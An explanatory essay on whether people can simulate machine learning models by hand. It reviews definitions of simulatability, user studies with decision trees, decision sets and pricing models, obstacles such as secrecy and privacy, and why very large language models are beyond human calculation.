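# Limits on human simulation of machine learning models: size, secrecy and private data

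## What it means for a person to simulate a model

A machine learning model is a procedure, learned from examples, that turns an input such as a loan application into an output such as a decision to approve it. The model is human-simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input without running it on a computer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how far people can understand such models, call this property simulatability. Many models that now inform decisions about credit, bail and medical treatment do not meet this standard. The calculation may be too long for anyone to follow, the owner may keep the model secret, or publishing it may reveal private information about the people whose records were used to train it.

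*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why someone would want to simulate a model. A defence attorney's client has received a score from a machine-learned risk assessment. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct, which means running the model by hand. She may also want to argue about how much the score would change if some fact about her client were slightly different, which means working out the model's output for the changed facts.

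An input is the set of facts a model receives about one case, and an output is what the model returns, such as a yes or no, a number, a label or a passage of text. The model calculates the output from the input using parameters, also called weights. These are numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers.

Suppose a bank calculates a loan applicant's score as 3 times her years in employment minus 2 times her number of late payments, and approves the loan if the score is at least 4. The inputs are the years and the late payments, and the parameters are the 3, the 2 and the threshold of 4. An applicant with 4 years in employment and 3 late payments scores 3 × 4 − 2 × 3 = 6, so the bank approves the loan. Reaching that decision takes four operations: two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison.

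### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Working out that this applicant gets her loan is forward simulation, in which a person is given an input and must produce the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for one input and must work out what the output would be if the input changed. For example, a fourth late payment would lower the applicant's score to exactly 4, which still passes, but a fifth would lower it to 2, and the bank would refuse the loan.

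Researchers define the counterfactual task differently. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), the person sees an explanation, an input and an output, and has to say what must change for the model to reach a desired output. This means working backwards from the output, and there can be several answers. An applicant with 4 years in work and 5 late payments would get the loan with one fewer late payment (a score of 4) or one more year in work (a score of 5). She cannot undo a late payment, so only the extra year would help her. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, raises this difficulty about real loans, where the easiest change differs from one applicant to the next and a lender seldom knows how hard each change would be for each person.

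The more recent *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), on language models, runs the task forwards, from input to answer. The original input x consists of a context and a question, and the model M gives the answer y = M(x). The experimenter keeps the context but changes the question to make a new input x′. A person who has seen x, y and x′ must then predict M(x′). If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this version has a single right answer, which makes it much easier to score.

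The term is used loosely, which has caused some confusion about what researchers have already done. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) claims that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models. But the year before, Slack and colleagues had asked 1,000 participants "what if" questions about altered inputs. For some models, they showed participants their own earlier working but gave them no blank boxes for a new calculation, which pushed participants towards judging the effect of the change instead of redoing the calculation.

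In both tasks the target is the model's output, whether or not it is correct. If the bank's rule approves somebody who goes on to default, "approve" is still the right answer for a person simulating the rule. If an experiment uses a model with yes-or-no outputs that is right nine times in ten, a participant who knows the subject well could match the model in 90 per cent of cases by giving the true answer every time, without learning anything about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* addressed this by balancing the test cases between ones the model gets right and ones it gets wrong. With an even split, the same participant would score 50 per cent.

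### Three kinds of transparency

The loan rule passes the strictest test in the literature, Lipton's (2016) version of simulatability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* asks whether a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton treats this as transparency of the whole model and describes two other kinds. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model (a weighted sum, like the loan rule) will settle on a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern neural networks.

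A model can have one of these properties without the others. Slack and colleagues named the inputs in their experiment with letters and gave them values such as a = −218 and b = −220, so that participants' knowledge of any real subject would not affect the results. A person can run such a model correctly without knowing what a stands for, so it is simulatable but not decomposable. A linear model with ten thousand plainly named inputs is decomposable because every weight has a meaning, but it is not simulatable, since the multiplications alone would take nearly 28 hours at ten seconds each.

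Decomposability is also less reliable than it looks. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader could calculate every prediction correctly and still be badly wrong about vaccines by taking the sign of that weight at face value.

Lipton admits that what counts as "reasonable time" is a matter of judgement, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that people's answers can differ by only several orders of magnitude. He concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. This seems right, and it means we can't say whether a decision tree is simulatable without knowing its size.

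Size itself can mean two things, and Lipton accordingly suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation for a single prediction. In the loan rule they coincide, because every parameter enters every decision. In a decision tree they separate, since a prediction follows one path from the root to a leaf and ignores the rest. Slack and colleagues work through a tree in which one input reaches its answer at a depth of 5 and another at a depth of 10. By their count the shallow case takes 17 operations and the deep one 32, or three for each branch and two at the end. (They include the step of looking up a value, so the loan rule would come to more than four by their method.)

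Rudin describes a model where the gap is even wider. It refuses a loan if any condition on a list holds, for example "at least 4 bad past trades", or "at least one recent delinquency" together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The list might have hundreds of entries, but a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her, and can check it quickly. Confirming an approval requires checking that every condition on the list fails. Rudin sets this aside by assuming that a lender must justify refusals but not approvals. That assumption is reasonable for credit but not for the attorney, who may need to check a favourable score as well as a bad one.

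Lipton contrasts this with post-hoc explanation, which gives people information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it computes. A system might justify calling a tumour malignant by showing similar tumours from its records or by generating a sentence of reasons. Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since how people make decisions may have little to do with how they explain them. Developers can offer post-hoc explanations without giving up an accurate model, but those explanations can be plausible and misleading, whether or not the developer intended it.

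### Following the calculation and knowing the behaviour

A person can reach a model's output in two quite different ways, and Lipton's strict test covers only one of them, doing the arithmetic. A clerk at the bank could follow a printed worksheet with instructions to multiply one box by 3 and another by 2, subtract, and compare the result with 4. The clerk would get every decision right without needing to know what the boxes mean. Slack and colleagues gave their participants a nearly identical worksheet. Participants had to multiply across and then add down, which required only arithmetic, and for the last step of some models they were given a formula to paste into a search engine. A correct answer on such a worksheet is good evidence that a person can execute the model, but weak evidence that the person understands it.

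A loan broker who has never seen the formula could learn to predict the bank's decisions by watching them for years. She might notice that applicants with no late payments or one need at least 2 years in work, those with two need 3 years, those with three or four need 4, those with five need 5, and those with six or seven need 6. She could then predict, without multiplying, every decision the bank makes about applicants with up to seven late payments and whole years of employment. She could not recover the parameters from her table, because a rule with 6, 4 and a threshold of 8 would produce the same table.

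The broker has a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how a system works and what it will do. Psychologists studied mental models of computer systems long before today's machine learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, suggests that combining prediction tasks with follow-up interviews is a promising way to study people's mental models of AI. The interviews help because correct predictions alone do not reveal which beliefs produced them.

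Mental models take little effort to use, but they go wrong in ways that worksheets do not. A customer who knows only that the bank refused someone with five late payments may conclude that five late payments always mean refusal. She will then be wrong about an applicant with five late payments and 5 years in work who gets the loan. In a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may learn to label anything orange a basketball. If it does, a user who believes that it recognises basketballs will predict its output correctly on every picture of that kind, but will be wrong about an orange pumpkin and will have had no earlier sign of the mistake.

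People fill gaps in a model's explanation with their own common sense, which the model may not share. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a language model is asked whether a monkey would outlive a human being on average. It says no, explaining that humans live for about 80 years. Two readers of that explanation may expect different answers from the model to a related question. The researchers tried to limit personal judgement by asking annotators whether the explanation logically implies an answer to the related question. If it doesn't, the question counts as unsimulatable and is excluded from the score. This makes the measurement cleaner but leaves out the cases where a real user would simply guess.

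### What prevents simulation

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, if it is proprietary, or both. An analyst who can inspect a complicated model at least knows which variables it uses and what form it takes, and can study it piece by piece. But an outsider may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple model that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

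The computer scientist Ed Felten, whose scheme Mueller and colleagues summarise, also distinguishes confidentiality from complexity, and adds two further problems, unreasonableness and injustice. These differ from the first two because they remain even when a person can simulate the model perfectly. Anyone can calculate the loan rule, but an applicant who fell behind on payments during an illness may still think it unfair.

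Privacy is a separate obstacle. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) lists four objections to making algorithmic decision systems fully transparent: sensitive data could leak, people could game the system, companies could lose their competitive edge, and the disclosed algorithms might be too opaque to reveal much. He argues that, to protect privacy, only oversight bodies should have access to whole datasets, while individuals should be free to inspect their own entries.

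A person needs only a model's parameters and one input to simulate it, not the training data. But parameters can reveal facts about the people whose records were used in training, so an owner with no commercial secret to protect may still have grounds to withhold a model. Inputs are also personal. For example, an applicant who suspects that a bank treated her worse than her neighbour can apply the bank's published rule to her own case, but she would need his employment history and record of late payments to apply it to his.

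Removing one obstacle can therefore leave a person no better able to simulate the model. De Laat describes bagging, in which a program builds several hundred decision trees from different samples of the data and combines their votes. If the bank replaced its rule with such a system and published every tree, an applicant could follow any one tree by hand, but simulating the model would mean following hundreds. If the bank kept the four-operation rule but did not publish it, she could not do the calculation at all.

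One obstacle can also lead to another. A rule as small as the bank's is hard to keep secret, because anyone who can submit trial applications could reproduce the broker's table with a few dozen of them. Rudin observes that this gives the owner of a proprietary model a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires.

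## How well people simulate small models

People make mistakes in simulating a model even when it is small and its owner has published it. Researchers measured how often this happens in three studies published between 2019 and 2021, with 5,700 online participants in total. They also tested which features make a model hard to simulate, and whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it is wrong.

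### Trees, weighted sums and small networks

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, each of the 1,000 participants saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order. A logistic regression is a weighted sum like the bank's loan rule, with a final formula that turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. In a neural network, the results of one layer of weighted sums become the inputs to the next layer. Each model had two, three or five inputs and answered yes or no. The researchers created the training data so that every model could classify its test cases perfectly. They dropped a plan to include models with ten inputs after seeing how long people took in a trial run.

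Participants followed the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models they filled in worksheets, with a separate page for each layer of the network. One network worksheet in the paper starts with the inputs a = −85 and b = −17. For the first node (one of the weighted sums in the network), the participant multiplies a by −2.42 and b by 0, adds the results and then adds 0.84, which gives 206.54. Whenever a node's total is negative, she writes down 0 instead. The other two nodes on the page give 16.42 and 0. She carries these three numbers to the second page, where three more nodes combine them with new weights. Their totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so she writes down three zeros. On the last page she multiplies the zeros by three more weights, subtracts 4.78 and puts the result through the final formula, which gives a number far below 0.5, so the network's answer is no.

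The network on the worksheet has two hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the final sum) of three nodes each, but Slack and colleagues write in a footnote that their network had one hidden layer of three nodes. Both versions are tiny. With two inputs, the network on the worksheet has 25 parameters and takes 18 multiplications, while the one in the footnote would have 13 parameters and take 9. The worksheet is probably the better guide because it is what participants saw.

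Participants then had to give the model's answer for a slightly changed input, such as a = −89 with b still at −17. They could see their earlier working but had no boxes for new calculations. In this case the answer is still no, and they could work that out without redoing the sums. Two of the second-page totals were 221 and 85 below zero, so changing a by 4 was unlikely to make them positive, and the third total does not depend on a.

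Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that half of the right answers were yes and the changed input altered the answer half of the time. Guessing, or always repeating the first answer for the changed input, would therefore give the right answer 50 per cent of the time. They analysed the responses of the 930 participants who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition test.

| Model | Right on original input | Right on changed input | Right on both |
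|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing alone would get half of the answers right, so these scores overstate how many people could follow the models. If everyone who could follow a model answered correctly and everyone else guessed, a score of 77 per cent would mean that about 54 per cent of participants could follow the tree, compared with 27 per cent for logistic regression and 20 per cent for the network. This correction is rough, but it suggests that most people failed at worksheets that required little more than multiplying and adding. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand what they were meant to do on the worksheets.

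Participants did better with trees than with logistic regression or the network on both tasks. They did reliably better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input, but not on the original input, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

Slack and colleagues treat the network score on the changed input as indistinguishable from chance, but this depends on a strict statistical correction. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from 50 per cent if everyone were guessing. The researchers multiplied each p-value by 28 because they had considered 28 tests and some would look significant by luck. This raised the p-value for the network score from about 0.03 to 0.78. Participants may therefore have done slightly better than guessing, but 54 per cent accuracy is too low for an attorney to rely on.

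Participants also took much longer to simulate the network than the other models, and some spent more than 30 minutes on it. They probably kept going because they feared losing their payment. Slack and colleagues point out that someone who only wanted to check a result might give up.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted one number to predict how hard any model is to simulate, and they chose the operation count. They rewrote the prediction code of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, in plain Python and recorded every arithmetic and logical operation it performed on a given input. At each branch of a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended and chooses a direction. In their example tree, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32, and most of these operations come from those steps.

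A person who performs more operations is likely to make more mistakes. If they get each operation wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing 17 operations without a mistake is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84 per cent. The chance falls to about 72 per cent for 32 operations and about 37 per cent for 100. In practice, the accuracy of final answers falls more slowly than this, because many mistakes do not change a yes to a no. On the worksheet above, a participant could have been off by 50 in every total on the second page and still reached the right answer.

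In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people took longer as the operation count rose. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the count rose, but there was no clear trend for logistic regression or networks, each of which they tested over only a narrow range of counts. Those two ranges did not overlap, so it is hard to tell whether people struggled with networks because networks take more operations or because of something else about them.

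The same problem affects the paper's best-known number. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that takes more than 100 operations. The suggestion is tentative because they did not test any other kind of model of that size, and they say that further work is needed, so 100 operations is not an established limit.

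A more basic problem is that operation counts measure the computer's work instead of the person's. Someone reading a flow chart can see that a path has ended, but the program needs an operation to check. Multiplying −85 by −2.42 counts as one operation, and so does comparing two numbers, which is far easier. The counts can also include unnecessary work. The final formula in the logistic regression gives a result above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so a participant who knew this could have skipped the formula and checked the total's sign.

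A measure that doesn't need human participants would still be useful, since user studies are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes running time and memory use as measures for programs that choose an agent's actions, for example in a game. The researchers argue that these are adequate stand-ins for simulatability. The two measures can probably tell a tiny program from a huge one, but they have the same weakness as operation counts when two programs are close in size.

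Measures of how well people simulate a model also depend on what counts as the model's input. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees and other simple models to imitate neural networks that play Atari video games, then asked people to work out the agent's next action from the simple model. The simple model's inputs are 16 numbers that another neural network extracts from four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels (28,224 values in total), so a person can follow such a tree by hand only after a computer has done most of the computation.

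### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the structure of one type of model, the decision set, which is a collection of independent if-then rules. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. There were two versions with the same logic. In the recipe version, the rules described which foods an alien liked in different settings, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the clinical version, the rules described which drugs would treat an alien's symptoms.

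The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of three kinds of complexity:

- **Size.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line had 2 or 5 terms in its output.
- **Intermediate concepts**, which Lage and colleagues call cognitive chunks. A decision set might define "unwell" as "coughing, or both tired and hoarse" and then use "unwell" in its rules. There were 1, 3 or 5 of these concepts. Some decision sets gave them names, and others wrote out the full definition each time.
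- **Repetition.** The facts that participants were given about the alien came up 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

Participants did three tasks with each decision set. In the simulation task, they gave a recommendation that followed from the rules. In the verification task, they checked a proposed recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct.

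The table shows Lage and colleagues' estimates of how many seconds each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the decision set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

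Lage and colleagues rank intermediate concepts as having the largest effect, followed by size and then repetition. On these estimates, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds only 8 or 9. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either version. Overlap between rules is a form of repetition, so this result casts some doubt on earlier attempts to make decision sets easier to follow by reducing overlap.

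Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe version, but the p-values in their table are much smaller for the clinical version. They may have mixed up the two versions. The estimated effects are similar in both, so the ranking is the same whether the text or the table is right.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people slowed down when the rules got harder. They also kept only participants who answered all three practice questions correctly in one of two sets. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell as trees got deeper, perhaps partly because they required only simple addition.

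Of the 900 people whom Lage and colleagues recruited, only 367 remained in the analysis, and nearly all of the others had failed the practice questions. Most of those who remained had a degree. The researchers point out that the tasks were meant for experts and that some of the excluded people might have learned with more training. Still, well over half of this group of ordinary adults could not reliably follow a short set of rules after a tutorial.

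The counterfactual task was the hardest. It took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, depending on the experiment, and people made more mistakes on it. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were 76 per cent lower than for simulation in the clinical version and 82 per cent lower in the recipe version. Slack and colleagues' participants did just as well on the changed input as on the original when they used a tree, but their task was different. They only had to find the new answer, while Lage and colleagues asked whether a recommendation's correctness would change, which means checking it against the rules twice.

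### The role of working memory

Lage and colleagues chose these kinds of complexity partly because of earlier work in psychology. In 1956, George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the information they can keep in mind while thinking. An item can be a chunk of several smaller ones. For example, CIAFBINSA is hard to remember as nine letters but easy to remember as three chunks, CIA, FBI and NSA.

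Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower at following rules when intermediate concepts had names, even though a name would seem to give them one thing to remember instead of several. They suggest that separate definitions make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather deal with one long line than two short ones. Familiarity may also matter, since participants had to look up the meaning of each new concept, whereas most Americans already know what the CIA is. Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether names would help once people know the concepts better or use them more often.

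The psychologist Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept is related to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. For example, "employed and debt-free" mentions two conditions. "Employed or debt-free, but not both" needs four, because its shortest formula is "employed and not debt-free, or debt-free and not employed". Extra rules usually make the formula for a decision set longer, so Feldman's result suggests that larger decision sets take longer to process.

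Feldman studied how people learn concepts, whereas participants in these experiments had the rules in front of them. His result is more relevant to the loan broker, who has to work out the bank's rule from its decisions, than to the clerk with a worksheet. Miller's limit of seven items is also less relevant to the clerk, who can write things down instead of remembering them. A model with far more than seven parts can therefore still be simulatable on paper.

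People may simulate some models less accurately when they can't write things down. When Slack and colleagues removed the blank boxes for the changed input, the number of correct answers fell by 57 for the network and 13 for logistic regression, but rose by 2 for trees. Limited memory could explain this, since someone following a tree only has to remember her place, which the flow chart shows. But the same pattern would appear if participants did not want to repeat a long calculation, and the researchers did not measure memory directly.

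### Whether seeing the model helps people catch its mistakes

One reason to want a simulatable model is that people might notice when it is wrong. Lage and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a problem by carefully inspecting a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but only because doctors treated those patients more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed treatment could have endangered them.

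In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary users would catch a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Some people saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It estimated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Others saw a model with eight features. Only half of each group could see the numbers in the model.

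The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented. In the first two experiments, everyone who was given a model first practised on ten apartments and saw its price for each, so even people who could not see inside the model had a chance to learn how it behaved.

These participants then guessed the model's price for new apartments before seeing it. People who could see the two-feature model made the smallest errors. Those who could see the eight-feature model made the largest, and did worse than people who could not see inside the model. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, when the average apartment cost $1.2 million. The researchers had not planned the comparison involving the visible eight-feature model, but they found the same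 result in both experiments. The result suggests that publishing a model can make it harder to simulate if there is too much to take in.

At the end, the experiment used two unusual apartments to test whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the model were worse at noticing this, although the researchers had expected them to be better. Their estimates stayed closer to the model's price, and those who saw the two-feature model gave an average of $1.48 million. The second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

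The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one, and among those with a model, the people who could see inside it were less accurate. For ordinary apartments the model was useful, and participants would have done better to accept its price than to adjust it.

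In the third experiment, seeing the model did not make people worse at catching its mistakes. The main difference from the first two experiments was that people had to estimate each apartment's price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People who could see the model may have had so much information on the screen that they overlooked the number of bathrooms, and making their own estimates first may have forced them to notice it. People may also have been influenced by their own guesses of the model's price. In the first two experiments, people who simulated the model well guessed that it would give the odd apartment a high price, and their own estimates stayed close to that guess. People who could not see the model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price and their own estimates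 were better.

The fourth experiment helped separate these explanations. Participants no longer guessed what price the model would predict, so those guesses could not influence them. People who could see the model were still worse at correcting its mistakes. But when the researchers added a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. This supports the idea that people missed the bathrooms because of everything else on the screen. It also means that the problem came from seeing the model, since nobody in this experiment had to simulate it.

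Knowing a model well may have another drawback. In a small additional experiment, people who could see the two-feature model began to give estimates close to the model's price before they had seen that price. They seem to have absorbed the formula. This helps them simulate the model, but it makes their own judgement less useful as a check on it, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

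Despite these results, simulatable models may still help people who are looking for errors. The participants were not property experts, and they were pricing one apartment after another instead of looking for flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they used the visible numbers to design the unusual apartments. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew it would overprice a small apartment with three. The researchers who examined the pneumonia model were also looking for problems, as a defence attorney checking a client's score would be. She may therefore benefit from a simulatable model even if a busy judge who sees the same model every day does not.

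More recent studies have found much the same. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see the model had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). Similarly, in the first New York experiment, the four groups' average errors for ordinary apartments differed by at most $16,000.

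*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives another reason why good simulation may not help people find errors. Among participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted the AI's output at least 80 per cent of the time, but only 12 of them correctly stated its rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two said they had found no pattern. The researchers note that it is hard to describe a rule about unfamiliar data in a few sentences, so some participants may have understood more than they could put into words. But someone who believes the wrong rule will have trouble explaining what is wrong with the real one, even if she predicts its outputs well.

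## Why very large models are beyond human simulation

The neural network on Slack and colleagues' worksheet had 25 parameters, and most participants still could not simulate it reliably. The largest models that companies publish today have over a trillion. Lipton thinks that humans cannot simulate a large enough model of any type, but he bases this on the limits of human cognition and does not prove it.

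His argument works even though people disagree about what counts as a reasonable time. Suppose one person would spend ten minutes simulating a model, and another would spend nearly two years without a break. At one operation a second, the first could do 600 operations and the second about 60 million. Their limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so they could disagree about a model that takes a million operations, but both would rule out one that takes 100 billion.

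### The arithmetic for a current model

Mistral Large 4, a language model from a French company, takes about that many operations to produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active (used to produce a given token). Secrecy is not the obstacle, since anyone has been able to download the weights since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

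Most of the calculation consists of weighted sums, as in the small networks on the worksheets. Each active parameter therefore accounts for about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so one token takes about 104 billion operations. At one operation a second, day and night, a person would need about 3,300 years to produce one token and 66,000 years to produce an answer of 20 tokens. Just reading all the parameters, at one a second, would take 33,000 years.

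If anything, these figures are too low, because few people can multiply two long decimals in a second and the estimate leaves out the calculations that relate each token to the earlier ones. Those calculations grow with the length of the text, which can reach a million tokens. Computers do all this work so cheaply that Mistral AI charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output, or about a five-thousandth of a cent for one token, which would take a person 3,300 years to calculate.

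The two parameter counts correspond to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The counts differ because Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into specialised parts. According to news.at, only four of its 128 experts work at each step, along with one that is always in use. This cuts the computation for one token by a factor of about 20. But different tokens can use different experts, so a person working through a long answer would need many more than 52 billion parameters.

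In a decision tree, the gap between the two subtypes can be much wider. A full tree with 30 levels of questions has more than a billion leaves, and reading them at one a second would take 34 years. But a person only has to answer 30 questions to reach a leaf. By Slack and colleagues' method, that is 92 operations, just under the 100 at which they suspected people begin to struggle. So an enormous model can still be fairly easy to simulate for any one input, though Mistral Large 4 is out of reach on both measures.

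### How mistakes add up

Even someone who lived long enough to finish would make mistakes. With the 1 per cent error rate from the earlier example, she would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 operations without a mistake and a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000. Over 104 billion operations, she would make about a billion mistakes. To have an even chance of making none, she would need an error rate of no more than about one in 150 billion.

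As with small models, many of these mistakes would not change the final answer. A language model's last step scores every token in its vocabulary. If the program always picks the token with the highest score, a mistake matters only when it changes which token scores highest. Large models can also tolerate small errors in their parameters. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* describes a compressed version that stores each parameter in about 4 bits (each a 0 or 1). Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so nearly every parameter is slightly off. Mistral AI would be unlikely to offer this version if these errors ruined its answers.

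Human mistakes can be large, however. A lost minus sign or misplaced decimal point can completely change a total. A wrong token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single mistake can change the rest of an answer. Many programs also pick tokens partly at random, so a person would need the same random numbers to get the same answer.

### Finishing the calculation

People who say that nobody could simulate a very large model "in principle" may mean that nobody could finish the calculation, that nobody could grasp the whole model, or that no short and exact description of it exists. These claims need different arguments, and only some of the claims can be defended against the obvious objections.

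No individual could finish simulating a very large model. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 288 million seconds, so one token from Mistral Large 4 would take about 360 working lives. But this is a limit on one person's time, and the usual reply is that teams, paper and unlimited time would remove it. A commenter on the online essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* points out that a person with enough time and scratch paper could carry out any algorithm that a programmer can write in a standard language.

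A million people, each doing one operation a second, could complete 104 billion operations in about 29 hours if they shared the work perfectly. In practice they would take longer, because each layer of the network depends on the results of the layer before.

A team could also correct mistakes by having 15 people do each operation separately and accepting the majority's answer. If each person were wrong 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the team would get all 104 billion operations right about 94 per cent of the time. The method would not help if all 15 had copied the same misprinted number. With this repetition, the job would take a million people 18 days.

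The reply is therefore right that human beings could produce the output. But a simulation of this kind lacks most of what people want from a simulatable model. A defence attorney who only needs to check that a published model gave her client a certain score can run it on a second computer, which would be cheaper and more accurate than a million clerks. If she wants to understand the score, the clerks can't help her, because each of them has seen only a tiny part of the calculation.

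*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022), which covers both large models and the data behind them, shows a similar gap. Sarkar estimates how long it would take to check the labels of the 14 million images in ImageNet, a widely used research dataset. At 30 seconds an image and eight hours a day, one person would need over 40 years, but fifty people would need less than 300 days. He describes datasets of this size as unknowable at human scale. By his figures, a modest team could look at every image, but no member would know the whole dataset afterwards.

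### Grasping the whole model

In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that nobody could do this with a very capable model. If a person could simulate a model in her head, she could produce its outputs, so she would be as good at the task as the model. Therefore, no human can simulate a model that is better than every human at its task. For example, someone who could simulate the best chess program at the board would play as well as the program.

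The argument's weak point is the phrase "better than every human being". We normally compare a model with people who have not learned how it works. The argument holds only if the model would still be better than people who had learned how it works, and assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion. A commenter on the essay objects that training might discover a radically simple method that nobody had thought of, which people could then follow easily.

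A model can outperform people and still be simple enough for them to simulate. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program that goes first and always leaves a multiple of four will win every game, even against people who have played for years without spotting the trick. A child can learn to simulate it in a minute. Similarly, the two-feature apartment model priced ordinary apartments better than the participants who used it, although anyone with a calculator could reproduce its prices.

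The commenter adds that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, does not produce such radically simple models. That seems right for current language models, but it only describes how researchers build models now. The skill argument makes it unlikely that anyone could simulate a superhuman model in her head, but does not rule it out.

According to the essay, the strict definition also excludes some programs that people understand well, such as Monte Carlo tree search, a method for playing games. The program tries many possible continuations, records how often each move leads to a win and picks a move with a good record. Nobody could do this fast enough to win a real game, but anyone who has learned the method knows how the program chooses its moves.

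In a proposed alternative test, a person studies an algorithm for a few hours, gives back all her materials and then has to run the algorithm using only a pen and blank paper. She can take as long as she likes, but without a printout of the parameters, she has to have understood or memorised the algorithm. She could do this for Monte Carlo tree search but not for a large neural network.

Readers raised two good objections to the test. The first is that a large decision tree would also fail it, because nobody could remember all of the tree's questions, and the author accepts this. The second is that someone could memorise the training procedure and retrain the network on paper. The author replies that they would also have to remember the training data and the parameters' random starting values, and that they would then understand how the network was trained but not how it makes decisions.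 The author admits that the test is informal, but it is a better guide to whether someone understands a model than their ability to complete a worksheet.

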